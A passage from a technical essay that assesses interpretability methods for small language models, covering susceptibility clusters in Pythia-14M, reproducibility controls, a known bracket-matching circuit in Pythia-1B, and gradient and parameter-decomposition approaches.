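The clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M raise a different doubt, which is whether they describe the network at all. In the mode decomposition that Gordon and colleagues use to explain them, a token's propensity profile s(xy) comes from the text alone. The network enters only through a constant shift and a linear map ι, which turns the profile into a susceptibility vector. The distance between two such vectors therefore satisfies

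‖χ_xy − χ_x′y′‖ ≤ ‖ι‖ · ‖s(xy) − s(x′y′)‖,

where ‖ι‖ is the largest factor by which the map stretches any vector. Tokens with similar profiles will have similar vectors under any map that doesn't stretch them too much, including one with random entries. A random map into 32 dimensions, the number of components in Pythia-14M, typically distorts relative distances by only about 12 per cent. Groups that are well separated in the text would survive this, and a clustering algorithm would find them even though the map had nothing to do with language.

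Clusters can form only if the map discards most of the fine distinctions between contexts, since complete profiles are always at right angles to each other, but a network may do this without training. In an untrained transformer, the output at a position probably depends much more on the current token than on the exact wording a hundred tokens earlier. Small changes to the weights would then shift the losses on similar continuations in similar ways. An untrained network of the same architecture is therefore a better comparison than a random map.

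Other interpretability methods have done badly in this comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks train, cites work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, as did saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. This weakens the argument that the susceptibility clusters are meaningful because about half of them match an autoencoder feature. The two methods could agree because both pick up the same regularities in the text.

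Several controls could help to separate the text from the network.

| Control | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | No published clusters | – |
| Early checkpoints | Small transformer | Patterns still mixed at step 900 |
| Different random seeds | Four small transformers | Similar maps of tokens, but different heads in the induction group |
| Different methods, same outputs | Automata and bracket classifiers | Responses depend on the method |
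| Weight changes that ignore the loss | Pythia-14M | 288 clusters instead of 510 |

The first control would be easy to run, because the Pythia models come with saved checkpoints going back to the random starting weights. Baker and colleagues estimated responses at step 0 of the small transformer, but only to whole datasets, and they did not analyse that step separately. The result would need careful interpretation, because an untrained network is far from a minimum, so first-order effects would contribute to its responses.

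The early checkpoints are the best available evidence that the response patterns depend on training. Wang and colleagues used the same text throughout, so the text alone cannot explain why the patterns were mixed at step 900 and sorted later. Noise may have hidden some structure at step 900, when the share of the response that differs between heads was only a quarter of its final value. But the patterns were also mixed along the main axis, where noise should matter least. This evidence covers eight broad token categories in a very small model, and doesn't show how many of the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M depend on training.

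The maps of the four small transformers look alike, and the groups from Pythia-14M stay together in larger models, but this agreement could come from similar structure in the networks or from the text they share. The heads provide clearer evidence. The text does not determine whether head 1:0 or head 1:6 will perform induction, yet the analysis identifies the right heads in each run. The columns of the response matrix therefore contain information about the particular network, even if the rows mostly describe language.

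A response can also depend on training without revealing a mechanism. If it measures how fragile a prediction is, it will change as the network learns to predict better, whatever method the network uses. To rule this out, researchers need to compare networks that give the same outputs by different methods. The automata meet this condition exactly, and the bracket classifiers in *Patterning* nearly do. Their responses differ, which is the strongest evidence that responses are linked to mechanism, but both cases are small artificial tasks.

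*Interpreting Complexity*, a blog post on a related technique, describes a test on inputs that are known to differ. A small network learned to classify handwritten digits, 10 per cent of them mislabelled, so it had to memorise those examples. The technique tracks the loss on each input as SGLD varies the weights. A linear model trained on these losses identified the mislabelled examples with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Memorised and normal inputs also formed separate clusters, which the post treats as evidence about the network's internals. But a picture of a 3 labelled 7 is also unusual as data, so the experiment does not fully establish whether the clusters reflect the network's internals or the data.

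### What happens when training continues

Even if a response is a property of the network, it may not predict what happens when the network trains further. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, published in November 2026, Truong Xuan Khanh measures how networks respond to a disturbance during actual training. The networks are one-layer transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo 97. They train on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and are tested on the other half.

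The disturbance is a pulse of weight decay, a setting that makes the optimiser shrink the weights slightly at every step. Starting from a saved checkpoint, Khanh triples the weight decay for 200 steps and then restores it. A second copy of the network trains on the same batches without the pulse. The response is the difference between the two copies' log test losses at step 500. Khanh runs this experiment three times, with different batches, on each of 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs.

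If the response is a real property of a checkpoint, it should vary much more between checkpoints than between repetitions. Khanh measures this with the ratio

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repetitions).

At 500 steps the two variances were 0.133 and 0.009, so ρ was 0.93 and the responses were highly reproducible. They became much less reproducible with more steps because the random order of the data had an increasing effect, and ρ fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000.

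To test whether a checkpoint's response could be predicted without further training, Khanh computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, these descriptors helped predict which checkpoints would respond more than usual, even after allowing for the size of the weights and the training and test losses. The correlation on runs left out of the fitting was between 0.33 and 0.46.

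A harder task was to match each checkpoint with one in another run that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 per cent. As a placebo, Khanh kept the part of each descriptor that was predictable from the losses and weight size, and shuffled the rest between runs. The placebo improved the matches by a median of 12.9 per cent, and 30 of 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real descriptors. Most of the apparent benefit therefore did not come from information about the response. The test could have missed a weak real benefit, because it reliably detected an artificial signal only when that signal was nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real descriptors.

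The failed matching is not evidence against susceptibilities, because none of the fifteen descriptors is a susceptibility. A susceptibility measures how a component of the network responds to a change in the data, whereas the experiment disturbs the optimiser and measures the loss of the whole network. The experiment also covers only one architecture and one task, and Khanh warns that networks learning this task may behave in unusually regular ways.

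Its standard of reproducibility does apply to susceptibilities, but no experiment has yet tested them against it. Researchers could train from one checkpoint for a few hundred steps with more weight on a certain kind of token, and repeat this with different batches. They could then check whether the component losses change reproducibly and whether the response matrix predicts the changes. *Patterning* trained new networks on altered data, so it did not measure how any particular checkpoint responds.

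The difference between predicting and matching also matters for clustering. Suppose two numbers describe each checkpoint. The first determines its response and varies by about 1, while the second is irrelevant and varies by about 10. A regression would quickly find the first number, but the checkpoint's nearest neighbour would depend almost entirely on the second. The clusters in Pythia-14M also depend on nearest neighbours, so a response matrix could contain accurate information about mechanisms while its clusters reflected something else. Nor do neat clusters show that the matrix contains information about mechanisms.

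### Comparison with a known circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers had already identified the heads of the small transformer, but no such reference was available for the larger Pythia models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, also from November 2026, provides one. Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun studied how Pythia-1B completes strings of nested brackets at all 154 of its saved checkpoints. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately.

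Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit by intervening on the network. They assigned 26 components to five stages, which encode the brackets, keep track of the open ones, identify the type needed, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. They tested this account by removing the part of the internal activity that should record which brackets are open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

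They then measured how the predictions change when one component's weights vary slightly. The Fisher trace is the total curvature of this change over all directions. A second measure counts the directions in which the weights are tightly constrained, and a third, the gain Fisher, measures the effect of slightly rescaling the component's output. If these local measures reflect causal roles, they should change during training when the effect of ablating the component changes. The table gives the median rank correlation between the change in each measure and the change in the ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next. The last column replaces each component's own ablation effect with the median over the whole model.

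| Measure | Component's own ablation effect | Median ablation effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The first row shows that a moderate correlation can be misleading, because the Fisher trace correlates with a component's own causal effect hardly more strongly than with the trend of the whole model. The gain Fisher is specific to its component, but it is close to an ablation, since ablating a component means rescaling its output to zero. The count of constrained directions is the most interesting of the three because it comes from the weights and is fairly specific, but its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more influential by acting more strongly along directions that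 are already constrained, which does not raise the count.

At the final checkpoint, the components' estimated LLCs ranked them similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which nobody had identified a circuit. Local geometry agrees with causal importance on the task for which the circuit was found, but it is unclear how far this agreement extends beyond that task.

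The results for groups are more relevant to modules. The eight heads in the first layer can substitute for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the individual ablations. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not in their joint effect (0.03). Ji and colleagues also measured the curvature that arises only when two components vary together. In pairs from the circuit, it correlated at about 0.15 with the part of the joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations do not explain, compared with 0.05 in control pairs. This result held on three sets of inputs, but it is a weak signal of the interaction that makes a group of parts a module.

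These measurements are not susceptibilities, because Ji and colleagues did not change the data. Their averages over random weight changes also cancel the cubic terms of the loss, which Elliott and Murfet consider the main source of structured responses. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes structural inference, but it shows that agreement between local geometry and ablation can come mostly from a trend across the whole model, much as the shared response dominates the matrix for the small transformer.

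It also allows a direct test. Researchers could estimate how all 144 components respond to bracket tokens, then check whether the 26 circuit components stand out and whether those in the same stage respond alike. The cost should be manageable, since a single checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, which has more than twice as many components, cost about $5,000. If the test succeeded, it would be the first time an independently identified circuit in a language model of this size had been recovered from its susceptibilities.

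### Gradients and learned subcomponents

Other methods look for parts larger than a single neuron but smaller than the whole network. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suggested that networks learn in discrete units, which they called quanta. To find them, they computed the gradient of the loss on each token, which shows how to change the weights to predict that token better, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Gordon and colleagues note that most of the resulting clusters involved predicting one particular token, with exceptions such as newlines in text with a fixed line length.

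Clustering the same 780,000 tokens by gradient would be a natural baseline for the susceptibility clusters, and it would not require sampling. Under the local posterior, the covariance between two tokens' losses is approximately a sum over directions. Each term is the product of the two losses' slopes divided by nβa + γ, where a is the curvature in that direction. Without the denominator, the sum would measure how well the two gradients agree. With the settings for Pythia-14M, the denominator only ranges from 300 to 600 for curvatures between 0 and 100, so in those directions the covariance is almost the same as a comparison of gradients. A component's susceptibility is a different covariance, in which curvature matters more, but tokens whose losses change together will still tend to have similar susceptibilities. Clustering by either gradient or susceptibility produces groups of tokens,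 not groups of network parts.

Parameter decomposition searches for the parts themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Another network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

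Training pushes these estimates as low as possible while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the method weakens or removes any combination of the unimportant subcomponents. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations that change the output most. This deals with the problem of the eight interchangeable heads. If two subcomponents can replace each other, removing both changes the output even though removing either one alone does not, so the method cannot treat both as unimportant.

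A subcomponent is therefore defined partly by its causal role, whereas structural inference has to establish that role afterwards. Subcomponents also need not match architectural units such as attention heads. Braun and colleagues found computations in the attention layers that spread over several heads. A response matrix with one column per head would split these computations up or mix them with other functions. They also used what they learned about the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

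But most of these parts are smaller than a module. Braun and colleagues developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger units but rarely used it, because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable already. A decomposition alone also doesn't show how the parts would respond to different training data. Researchers could combine the two approaches by estimating susceptibilities for subcomponents, or groups of them, instead of whole heads. Each subcomponent or group would need its own sampling chain under the present method, so researchers would probably have to start with the few subcomponents that matter for one behaviour.
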